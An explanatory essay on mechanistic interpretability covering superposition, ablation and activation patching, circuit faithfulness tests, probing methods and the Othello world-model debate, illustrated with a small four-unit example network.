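# What mechanistic interpretability can and cannot claim: inferred structure and direct inspection of neural networks

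## What can be read from a network and what has to be inferred

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on anywhere from a handful to many billions of numbers. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers by adjusting them over many examples to improve the network's answers. So the developers of a network that classifies photographs or continues a text usually have a working program but no account of the procedure it follows. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to supply one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by 29 researchers, sets the practical standard that knowledge of the mechanism should let someone predict what the network will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or reach some other practical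 goal with it. They thought the field still had a long way to go.

Anyone with a copy of a neural network can print every number in it. It is much harder to say what those numbers do, and most of the field's arguments come from this difficulty.

### The parts of a network

Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers a network learns during training, and after that they stay the same for every input. Activations are the internal numbers the network computes anew for each input.

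A neuron is the smallest working part. It multiplies each number coming into it by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple bent function. The usual textbook choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. A layer is a row of neurons working side by side, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its input. Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, writes the whole recipe in one line:

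a(l) = σ( W(l) · a(l−1) + b(l) )

Here a(l) is the list of activations in layer l, W(l) holds the weights, b(l) holds the biases, and σ is the nonlinear function. Without σ, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

Language models use a more elaborate design, the transformer. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, and at the end the model converts the final list into scores for possible next tokens. Within a layer, attention heads carry information between positions. Each head calculates how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and brings over a transformed mixture of what the stream holds at those tokens. Blocks of ordinary neurons then work on each position separately and add their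 results to the stream. A course page from the Bau Lab, a university research group, credits the idea of the residual stream to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Because every component adds to the same stream, its contents at any point are a sum of contributions, and a researcher can examine each one separately.

### Complete access

In an artificial network, a researcher can observe all units and connections at once, under any experimental condition, and can alter any of them, according to *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022). Biologists have much less access to brains. Their recordings usually cover a small share of an animal's neurons, and *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) reports that scientists could record nearly a whole nervous system, neuron by neuron, only in the worm *C. elegans*.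 A biological neuron's output can also differ even between identical experiments, as *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) points out.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the field a "strange science" for this reason. Physicists look for a formula behind messy observations. Interpretability researchers start with the formula, can make exact observations and repeat any experiment perfectly, and still have to run experiments to find out what is going on. (In practice there is some small print. Parallel hardware can produce tiny rounding differences between runs, and a company that serves its model only through an online interface gives outsiders no view of the inside at all.)

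Nothing in a network is hidden, but Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argued in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that people lack a short description of it. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough to play it without ever losing. Nobody knows a compact way to judge a position in Go, and a network that plays Go well may be complicated because Go is. They expected the same of any network that handles the ordinary world, because it has to store so many facts that can't be derived from anything simpler, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns hold them.

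This is a good argument against ever understanding a large network as a whole, but a weaker one against describing one thing that a network does. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer trained on modular addition (sums that wrap around, as on a clock face), which used a method based on Fourier transforms. Researchers recognised the method only after the fact, but the network did contain it, and it was compact. It is still unknown how often large models contain methods this compact.

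### Features, circuits and superposition

Describing a network briefly requires dividing it into units, and single neurons make poor units. A neuron often responds to several unrelated properties of the input, in which case researchers call it polysemantic. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) note in *Toy Models of Superposition* that it would be convenient if each neuron instead corresponded cleanly to one property, such as the colour red. Sharkey and colleagues make the more general point that networks do not divide naturally into their architectural components, whether neurons, attention heads or layers.

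A feature is a property of the input that a network is thought to represent, usually as a direction in activation space. The activations of a layer with 500 neurons are a list of 500 numbers, or a point in a 500-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed set of multipliers, one per neuron. Multiplying each activation by its multiplier and adding the results gives the strength of the feature. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal reasoning in interpretability, found that researchers use "feature" for individual neurons, directions, entries in a learned dictionary of directions, and nodes in a circuit. Two papers that both report "a feature for honesty" may therefore have found different kinds of things.

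Superposition is the representation of more features than there are neurons, using overlapping directions. For example, a layer that holds only two numbers can represent three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the reading along its direction is 1 and the reading along each of the others is −0.5. A ReLU turns the −0.5 into 0, so all three readings are correct. If the first two features are both present at strength 1, each lowers the other's reading by 0.5, so both readings fall to 0.5. If all three are present at strength 1, every reading is 0, the same as if none were present.

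*Toy Models of Superposition* calls that spillage interference, and the example shows why the arrangement helps only when features are sparse, meaning rarely active. In the paper's experiments, small networks with room for two features represented only the two most important of five when the features were dense, but more than two when they were sparse. Superposition can produce polysemantic neurons, but the two are distinct, as the essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues. A network with room for all its features can also have polysemantic neurons if those features don't align with individual neurons.

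A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is said to carry out some behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues divide finding one into three steps: splitting the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal.

### Naming is already an inference

Direct inspection means reading weights or recorded activations, or calculating exactly from them, without fitting another model. Multiplying weight matrices together, for instance, can show exactly how strongly one component's output feeds into another, but the result is still a set of numbers, and someone has to supply their meaning. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) observes that a network's inputs and outputs usually come with a meaning (a photograph, the score for "dog"), while the variables in between usually do not.

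To show how much freedom this leaves, Bleher uses the example of a network that sorts points on a plane by quadrant. A neuron that computes ReLU(x) seems to track one property, since it is active exactly when x is positive, while a neuron that computes ReLU(x + y) seems to mix two. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees reverses these descriptions, although no weight has changed. The first neuron seemed to track a single property only because the observer cared about the signs of x and y, so Bleher concludes that "any assignment of semantics is necessarily ours."

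One label may still be better than another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that an explanation can be right or wrong about a network's intermediate steps, so a faithful explanation should match the activations layer by layer as well as the final output. They compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists posited to explain what they could see. In terms of the vision scientist David Marr's levels of analysis, researchers know essentially everything about a network's implementation but have to infer its algorithm. Joshi and colleagues are more cautious, holding that evidence can at best identify a class of explanations that the available tests cannot tell apart. The two positions are compatible because the first concerns what there is to find and the second concerns what a given experiment can establish. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also admit that their programme depends on the conjecture that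 people can understand the algorithms networks learn.

### Four kinds of statement

Interpretability papers contain four kinds of statement, often in the same paragraph. The table's example is a language model that refuses some harmful requests. It is adapted from Joshi and colleagues, but the figure in the top row is invented.

| Kind of statement | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded number | On this prompt, one neuron in layer 12 had the value 3.1 | One recorded run |
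| Correlation | Activations in layer 12 predict whether the model will refuse | Many recorded runs, each with a note of whether the model refused |
| Effect of an intervention | Overwriting the activations in layer 12 makes refusals more frequent on the tested prompts | Runs in which the experimenter changed the activations, compared with runs left alone |
| Claim about the mechanism | The model computes its refusals in layer 12 | Interventions, plus grounds for ruling out other explanations that fit the same results |

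The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged causal questions on a ladder and argued that each rung needs different evidence. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) summarises the three rungs. Associations describe patterns in data, interventions measure causal effects, and counterfactuals ask how one past case might have gone otherwise. Evidence from one rung does not by itself justify a claim on the next. A recorded number sits below the lowest rung, because it is a fact about one run and gives no basis for predicting any other.

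A correlation between activations and behavior does not show that the activations cause the behavior. Suppose the activations in layer 12 predict refusal almost perfectly. An earlier layer might detect violent language and produce a signal that leaves a trace in layer 12 but causes the refusal by another route. Layer 12 would then predict refusal just as well without contributing to it. Joshi and colleagues accept such a result as evidence that refusal is decodable from the layer, but not that "the model represents refusal here".

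Researchers can test whether a component affects a model's behaviour by intervening on it. They replace its output with zero or an average (ablation), or with its activation from another run (activation patching), and see whether the behaviour changes. If it does, the intervention caused the change under the conditions tested. The result doesn't show whether other components could produce the same behaviour, or whether the effect would survive untested kinds of jailbreak (prompts written to get round the model's refusals). Calling a component "*the* refusal mechanism" implies both that no other component could produce refusals and that the effect would survive such jailbreaks.

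### Why counterfactual claims are the hardest

Counterfactual claims are about a single case. For example, if a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", a counterfactual claim might be that it would have output "Rome" if its fifth layer had held the activations that go with "The Colosseum is in". Average effects can't settle such claims, because an intervention that leaves the refusal rate at 50% may have changed no answers or reversed every one.

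Pearl's procedure for answering counterfactual questions has three steps. The first is to infer from what happened which background conditions must have been in place, the second is to change the one thing in question, and the third is to run events forward with the background held fixed. Joshi and colleagues say that ordinary activation patching performs only the second step. The other two require a structural model, which explicitly states what the variables are and how each depends on the others. The researchers think counterfactual claims about language models remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

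The claim seems too strong when put that broadly. Counterfactuals are hard in medicine because the same patient cannot both take a drug and go without it, but a network can be run on the same input repeatedly. Bleher, who also works in Pearl's framework, treats a simple feedforward network as a structural model, with the inputs as the background conditions and the weights determining exactly how everything else depends on them. If the input is recorded, no background conditions remain to be inferred. A rerun therefore gives the exact answer to a question about raw activations, as long as the question clearly states what changes and what stays fixed.

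That last condition brings the trouble back, because "What if this neuron had been silent?" has at least two readings. The experimenter can set the neuron to zero and leave its neighbours as they were, which may produce a combination of activations that no real input would cause. Or, as Bleher prefers, the experimenter can change the input until the neuron goes silent, which changes other neurons too. The two experiments can give different answers. The difficulty is worse for features. To ask how the model would have responded "had it not recognised the request as harmful", a researcher needs to know which activations make up that recognition and what else would have changed in its absence. This requires a structural model of the features, which nobody can read off the weights because it is the hypothesis under test. The pessimism of Joshi and colleagues is fair for claims of this sort, which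 are the ones people care about. Their own list of open research questions includes when patching and true counterfactual reasoning coincide in a transformer.

### The four-unit network

It helps to have a network small enough that every fact about it fits on a page. The following one has two inputs, a and b, each either 0 or 1, and four hidden units, h1 to h4:

- h1 = h2 = ReLU(a)
- h3 = h4 = ReLU(b)
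- s = h1 + h2 + 2·h3 − 2·h4
- y = ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1)

The last line clips s to the range from 0 to 1, so values below 0 become 0, values above 1 become 1, and values in between stay the same. There are only four possible inputs, so a complete record of the network's activity takes four rows.

| a | b | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 | s | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
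| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In every row y equals a. This follows from the algebra, because ReLU changes nothing on these inputs. So h1 and h2 both equal a, h3 and h4 both equal b, and s = a + a + 2b − 2b = 2a. When a is 0, s and y are both 0. When a is 1, s is 2, and clipping reduces it to 1, so y is 1.

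## Ablation and activation patching

Nobody can use algebra to work out how a language model with billions of weights works, as one can for the four-unit network. Researchers instead use ablation and activation patching, in which they overwrite the activation of one part of the model as it runs and observe the output. The conclusions they can draw depend heavily on which value they insert and which run they insert it into.

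### An experiment, step by step

Most language models complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To find out whether a given attention head contributes to this, a researcher runs the model three times, in the procedure that Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the original sentence and the researcher saves every activation.
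2. In the altered run, the model processes a sentence with a different answer, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to".
3. In the patched run, the model processes the altered sentence again, but the researcher overwrites the chosen head's output with the one saved from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual from whatever reaches them.

The researcher also needs a number for how far the answer has moved, and the usual choice is the logit difference. A logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible next token, so here the difference is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes the share of the clean behaviour that a patch recovers as

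recovery = (g_patched − g_altered) / (g_clean − g_altered)

where g is the logit difference in each run. Suppose, with invented values, that g is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the altered run and 1.5 in the patched run. Recovery is then 4.5 / 6, or 75%. Asiaee cuts off results below 0 and above 1, which keeps the averages well behaved but also hides any patch that overshoots or backfires.

Researchers can copy a clean activation into the altered run (denoising) to test whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, or copy an altered activation into the clean run (noising) to test whether the component is necessary for it.

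In the four-unit network, suppose the clean run has a = 1 and the altered run has a = 0. Copying h1 from the clean run into the altered one gives s = 1 + 0 = 1, so y flips from 0 to 1, fully recovering the clean output. Copying h1 from the altered run into the clean one gives s = 0 + 1 = 1, so y stays at 1. So h1 is sufficient but not necessary for y = 1, because h2 alone can bring s to 1.

If we change the network's last line to y = ReLU(s − 1), y still equals a on all four inputs, but s has to reach 2 before y reaches 1, so the network needs both units. The two results swap. Restoring h1 alone recovers none of the behaviour, and corrupting h1 alone destroys it. A researcher who ran the experiment in only one direction could report h1 as crucial in one of these networks and irrelevant in the other, although both produce the same output on every input.

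### Zeros, averages and borrowed values

Zero ablation is the simplest replacement, but Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) argue in *Interpretability in the Wild* that zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant, and zeroing the head removes that constant along with the information the head carries. Wang and colleagues prefer mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average activation over a reference set of inputs. Resampling ablation substitutes the component's activation from a single other input, so it is activation patching used to remove information.

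*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) explains that mean and resampling ablation delete only the information that varies across the reference inputs. Suppose a head's output encodes both that a name should come next and which name it should be. Replacing that output with its average over many sentences that all call for a name removes only the information about which name, while replacing it with zeros also removes the information that a name should come next.

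Here is the four-unit network's output y under several replacements. The mean of each hidden unit over the four inputs is 0.5.

| Replacement | a=0, b=0 | a=0, b=1 | a=1, b=0 | a=1, b=1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h1 set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h1 set to its mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| h1 and h2 set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h1 and h2 set to their means | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| h4 set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
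| h3 and h4 set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Zeroing h1 alone changes nothing, and neither does zeroing h2 alone, so a researcher who tested units one at a time this way would conclude that neither matters. But zeroing both destroys the behaviour. If h1 is replaced with its mean instead, it does seem to matter, since the output moves to 0.5 whenever a = 0. However, h1 is only ever 0 or 1 in normal operation, so its mean is a value it never takes. Miller and colleagues favour means and resampled values because these usually keep a model closer to its normal range of activations. That is a fair reason in language models, but the method doesn't guarantee this.

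The row for h4 is the most misleading. The output never depends on b, but zeroing h4 flips the answer at a = 0, b = 1, which makes it look as if it does. In normal operation, h3 and h4 cancel exactly. Zeroing only one of them leaves the other uncancelled, a state that no input could produce, and this changes the network's answer. Zeroing both leaves its answers unchanged.

### Three tests for a circuit

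Testing one component at a time can miss parts that back each other up, so researchers also test a whole circuit at once, by ablating everything outside it. Let M be the full network, C the circuit, and F a score for the behaviour averaged over the test inputs. F(C) is the score when the experimenter has knocked out everything except C. The notation C∖K means the circuit without the components in K. Wang and colleagues set three criteria:

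- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. The circuit alone should do about as well as the full network. Many papers report the ratio F(C) / F(M) as a percentage.
- **Completeness:** for every subset K of C, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small. The circuit and the network should go on matching when the same parts are missing from both.
- **Minimality:** for every component v in C there should be some set K of other components in C for which |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. Every component should make a difference in at least one situation.

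For the four-unit network, let F be the average of y when a = 1 minus the average of y when a = 0, so that F(M) = 1. With zero ablation, the circuit {h1} is perfectly faithful, because h1 alone still gives y = a. But it is not complete, because removing h1 leaves the circuit empty, with a score of 0, while the network still has h2 and scores 1. The circuit {h1, h2} is both faithful and complete.

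Minimality needs the extra set K because of backups like these. Removing h1 from {h1, h2} changes nothing, but removing it after h2 is gone lowers the score from 1 to 0, so h1 counts as needed. Using K also lets in units that do no useful work. If the whole network is treated as the circuit, h3 passes too, because the score is 0.5 once h4 is removed, and removing h3 as well raises it to 1. The test therefore counts h3 and h4 as needed even though they only cancel each other.

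Checking completeness also takes a lot of computation, because a circuit of 26 components has about 67 million subsets and each subset requires its own runs over the test inputs.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues developed these criteria while studying how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. They called this task indirect object identification. To their knowledge, the study was the largest attempt at the time to explain a natural behaviour of a language model from end to end, and the task became the standard test case for circuit methods. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference between the two logits was 3.56.

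They worked backwards from the output with a method called path patching. Ordinary patching changes what every later component receives from a head, while path patching changes only what travels along chosen routes, such as from the head to the output without passing through other heads. They took the replacement activations from matching sentences with three unrelated names, in which no name is the obvious answer.

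Patching the direct paths to the output revealed a few late heads with large effects. Three of them, the name mover heads, attend to "Mary" and copy it into the output. The researchers checked the copying separately by computing what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. The name was among the top five resulting tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

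Four S-inhibition heads turn the name movers' attention away from "John", the repeated name. They mostly signal where "John" first appeared in the sentence and, to a lesser extent, which name it is. Earlier heads that detect repetition supply that position. The whole circuit finds the names, drops the one that occurs twice and outputs the other. It has 26 heads in seven classes and uses 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position. Surprisingly, two of the heads make the right answer less likely.

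The circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference, and for each component there was a setting in which removing it changed the score by at least 1% of that difference. The circuit did less well on completeness. It matched the model when the researchers removed random subsets or whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst subsets found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's logit difference. A cruder circuit, without the backup heads and the heads that lower the correct answer's logit, scored better on faithfulness (a gap of 0.1 against 0.46) but much worse on the easier completeness tests.

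Better evidence for the account, to my mind an unusually good kind, would be a successful prediction about new sentences, and there is one. -->

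## Probes: information that is present but may not be used

Ablation and patching change a network's activations, whereas a probe only reads them. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun, from the activations of a network whose weights stay frozen. A high score shows only that a classifier can extract the property from the activations. Because probes take little compute and produce a single score, researchers can easily misreport a high score as evidence that the network uses the property.

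### Training and scoring a probe

The researcher runs the network on many inputs, saves the activations at one layer, and labels each set of activations with the property in question. The researcher then trains the probe on part of this data and measures its accuracy on the rest. A linear probe learns one weight per activation for each possible label and picks the label with the highest weighted sum. Some researchers instead use a small neural network, usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which can detect properties that a linear probe can't.

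In the four-unit network, the hidden activations on any input are (a, a, b, b). A probe that answers "b = 1" whenever h3 is above 0.5 is right on all four inputs. Yet the output doesn't depend on b, because the weights after the hidden layer make h3 and h4 cancel. This can't be detected from the probe's score, which depends only on the activations.

### Random labels and other yardsticks

Even the claim that a property is present needs some care, because the probe may have learned the task by itself. If the activations preserve which word the network is reading, a large enough probe with enough data can learn any labelling of words at all. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "cat" might always count as a verb, and trained the same kind of probe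 on these nonsense labels. The network can't have learned the nonsense, so the probe has to memorise it word by word. They call the gap between the two scores selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, giving a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0. An MLP probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was only 0.1 points more accurate on real parts of speech but far better at memorising random ones. Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. Probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

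*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the ideal solver of a control task is a pure memoriser. It also objects that the task looks little like language, because each word gets one fixed label, so "love" could be a noun or a verb but never both. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe ranked worst of those compared on selectivity, but the paper's other tests supported the opposite conclusion. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still teaches the method and treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property, which is reasonable if "encode" means only that the information is present.

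A different worry is that the input may give the property away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes scoring a probe between a floor, which is how well some simple part of the input already predicts the property, and a ceiling, which is how well the whole input could predict it:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

All three quantities are R² values, the fraction of the variation that a prediction explains. Garg trained small transformers to pool the results of several studies into one estimate, and probed them for a statistic that the pooling requires. When the data changed, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the new data contained less information to recover, not because the representation was worse. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, while the share recovered rose from 78% to 82%. Garg also rescored four well-known claims about what language models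 represent, and found that the input text alone largely explained some of them. In the four-unit network, b is an input, so if b counts among the simple inputs, the floor and the ceiling are both 1 and a perfect probe is no evidence of any computation.

### Removing the property and watching the behaviour

Garg acknowledges that none of these measures tests whether the network uses the property. If it does, removing the property from the activations should damage the network's behaviour. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe, removed from the activations the directions that the probe read, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they let the network finish its computation and compared its answers with its original ones.

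To delete a direction v from a list of activations h, one subtracts the part of h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h·v / v·v) v

In the four-unit network, deleting v = (0, 0, 1, 1) turns (a, a, b, b) into (a, a, 0, 0). The hidden units no longer carry b, but s is still 2a and y still equals a. Deleting (1, 1, 0, 0), which carries a, makes y zero on every input. The two deletions correctly show that the network uses a and ignores b.

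Suppose the first probe reads b from h3 alone. Deleting its direction, (0, 0, 1, 0), sets h3 to zero. As with zeroing h4 alone, the remaining unit is no longer cancelled, and the output flips from 1 to 0 when a and b are both 1. A researcher who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the network uses b and that the deletion removed b, which h4 still carries. A second round would delete h4 as well and restore y = a. So even in a network with four hidden units, the conclusion depends on how the researcher removes the property.

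Elazar and colleagues applied the procedure to BERT, a language model from 2018 that fills in missing words. In the first experiment, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly with its activations intact. All figures below are percentages.

| Property | Guessing the commonest label | Probe accuracy | Words right after removing the property | Words right after removing as many random directions |
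|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (fine) | 13.2 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 31.8 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 86.1 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe can identify phrase boundaries well above chance, but deleting the information about them does not make BERT's word predictions worse. The researchers concluded that these predictions depend on the other four properties and not on phrase boundaries, at least at the final layer, and that a probe's accuracy does not indicate how important a property is to the predictions.

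The evidence is uneven, though. To remove syntactic relations, the procedure deleted 738 of the 768 directions in that layer, and deleting 738 random ones did almost as much damage, so the first row is weak evidence about syntax. The rows for parts of speech are much stronger evidence. The result for phrase boundaries comes from text in which BERT could see the word it was predicting. When the researchers hid the word, as in most of BERT's training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 57.3%. BERT may therefore make slight use of phrase boundaries when it has to guess a hidden word.

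### Complete removal against selective removal

Deleting a property from a network's activations gives evidence about whether the network uses it only if the deletion removes the whole property, since any remainder could keep the output unchanged, and nothing else, since other losses could change the output. Correlated data makes it hard to remove one property alone. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for b on just two inputs of the four-unit network, (0, 0) and (1, 1). Since a and b always agree there, a probe that weights all four hidden units equally predicts b perfectly. Deleting its direction, (1, 1, 1, 1), changes the output at a = b = 1 from 1 to 0. The network appears to use b because the deletion also removed a.

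Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both problems in BERT. Their test sentences resemble "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb has to agree with "boy" and ignore "keys". They edited the activations to change or erase the number of the subject, and then checked the result with fresh probes trained on separate data:

- **Completeness** is 1 minus the distance between what the fresh probe reports about the subject and what it should report after a perfect edit. If the edit should make the subject plural and the probe puts 90% on plural, completeness is 0.9.
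- **Selectivity** is 1 minus the rescaled change in what a fresh probe reports about the other noun, which the edit should leave alone.

(This is a different selectivity from Hewitt and Liang's, and a different completeness from the one for circuits.)

No method did well on both completeness and selectivity. In the final layer, the removal procedure from amnesic probing scored 0.78 for selectivity but only 0.33 for completeness. AlterRep, which uses the same probes but pushes the activations to the opposite value instead of erasing them, scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity. Stronger, nonlinear edits tended to be fairly complete but scored only about 0.4 for selectivity, though they worked better in layers 1 to 9. Canby and colleagues suspect that erasing is the wrong approach. Changing "boy" to "boys" gives a possible sentence, but every English subject has a grammatical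 number, so the erased activations match no possible input.

Nobody can look up what BERT encodes, so Canby and colleagues had to use more probes to judge the removal. If information remains in a form that those probes miss, the completeness score will be too high.

### The board inside an Othello network

The best-known dispute about probes concerns Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million random legal games. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, but the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because another copy, trained without any games that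 began with one of the four possible opening moves, had an error rate of 0.02% on those games.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, hardly better than on a network with random weights. MLP probes were wrong on 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 26% on the random network.

To test whether the network uses the board information the probe finds, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations step by step until the probe's output changed to a different colour for one disc. They then compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves missed. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if its predictions had not changed. The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game can reach (0.06 against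 2.59), even though the network can't have seen such positions in training.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because of their labels. When they relabelled each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the perspective of the player about to move, a linear probe on the same network reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with a best of 75.0% for black and white. A black disc is "mine" on Black's turn and "yours" on White's, so a probe for colour has to combine whose disc it is with whose turn it is, which a weighted sum cannot do. Adding the probe's "mine" direction to the activations was enough to flip a disc, with an average of 0.10 errors. The same kind of intervention fails for b in the four-unit network, where adding (0, 0, 1, 1) would change a probe's reading of b without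 changing y.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) later stated that the board state "causally determines the model's outputs". *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the standard account, in which the network first updates its board state and then computes the legal moves from it.

Nanda and colleagues had already found evidence against the idea that the network first builds the board and then uses it to find legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the network often computed all the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the whole board, and this became more common towards the end. Edits to the board still worked in late positions, so they suggested that several circuits operate in parallel. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports a successful linear probe on a single-layer Othello network,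 which shows that the board can be readily decoded even when a network has little room to build it first and use it afterwards.

Another interpretation is that the network has learned many local rules, such as "if this square is empty, the next one is yours and the one beyond it is mine, this move is legal". Vafa and colleagues cite a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, for this view. Probes can't easily distinguish this from a learned board, because if enough local rules each track a few squares, a probe can assemble a board from their results, and editing those squares will change the moves. But *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the work with seven families of language model, including LLaMA-2 and Mistral, and claims more direct evidence that they learn the board.

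### What the networks do with a new task

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, left the activations alone and tested how networks learn. A network that has a model of the board, they reasoned, should rely on the board when it has to generalise from a few examples of something new. They trained their own networks, of five architectures, to predict Othello moves and then put each one through the following test:

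1. Give every board position a random label, 0 or 1, so that different orders of moves that reach the same position share a label.
2. Train the network a little further on 100 labelled sequences of moves.
3. Have it label sequences for which it has seen no label.
4. Repeat with 100 sets of random labels. Count how often the network gives the same answer for sequences that reach the same board, and different answers for sequences that reach different boards.

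In the table, 0 means no better than an uninformative network and 1 means perfect. The first number in each pair is for a network that started the test with random weights, and the second is for one that had learned Othello.

| Architecture | Same board, same answer | Different boards kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
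| Mamba | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

Learning Othello made four of the five architectures more consistent about a given board, but it made all five worse at telling boards apart. The transformer, the type of network Li and colleagues used, improved on neither measure.

Vafa and colleagues then looked at which boards the networks confused. All five networks were more likely to treat two boards alike if the boards allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board with the correct legal moves. The networks seem to have kept as much of the board as their original task required. Similarly, a transformer predicted planetary orbits almost perfectly, but after further training to predict forces, it implied a different and nonsensical law of gravity for each sample of solar systems.

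This is good evidence that these networks do not use the board as a general-purpose model. It is weaker evidence about Othello-GPT, which the researchers did not test. The networks they did test chose legal moves about 90% of the time, compared with 99.99% for Othello-GPT, and the test covered only sequences of up to ten moves. Further training also changes the weights, so a network could use a board to choose moves and still learn a new task without it.

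The two sets of results therefore conflict less than the phrase "world model" suggests. Li, Nanda and their colleagues showed that one network contains a decodable representation of the board, and that editing this representation changes the predicted moves as expected. They did not show that every move prediction depends on it. Vafa and colleagues showed that a network can predict moves well without habitually reasoning from the board. There is good evidence that Othello-GPT has a world model in the sense of a record of the board that affects its moves, but not in the sense of a representation that it would apply to any question about the board.

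### Decoding and use in larger models

Joshi and colleagues point to cases in large language models where a linear probe was highly accurate, but pushing activations along the probe's direction did not reliably change the model's behaviour.

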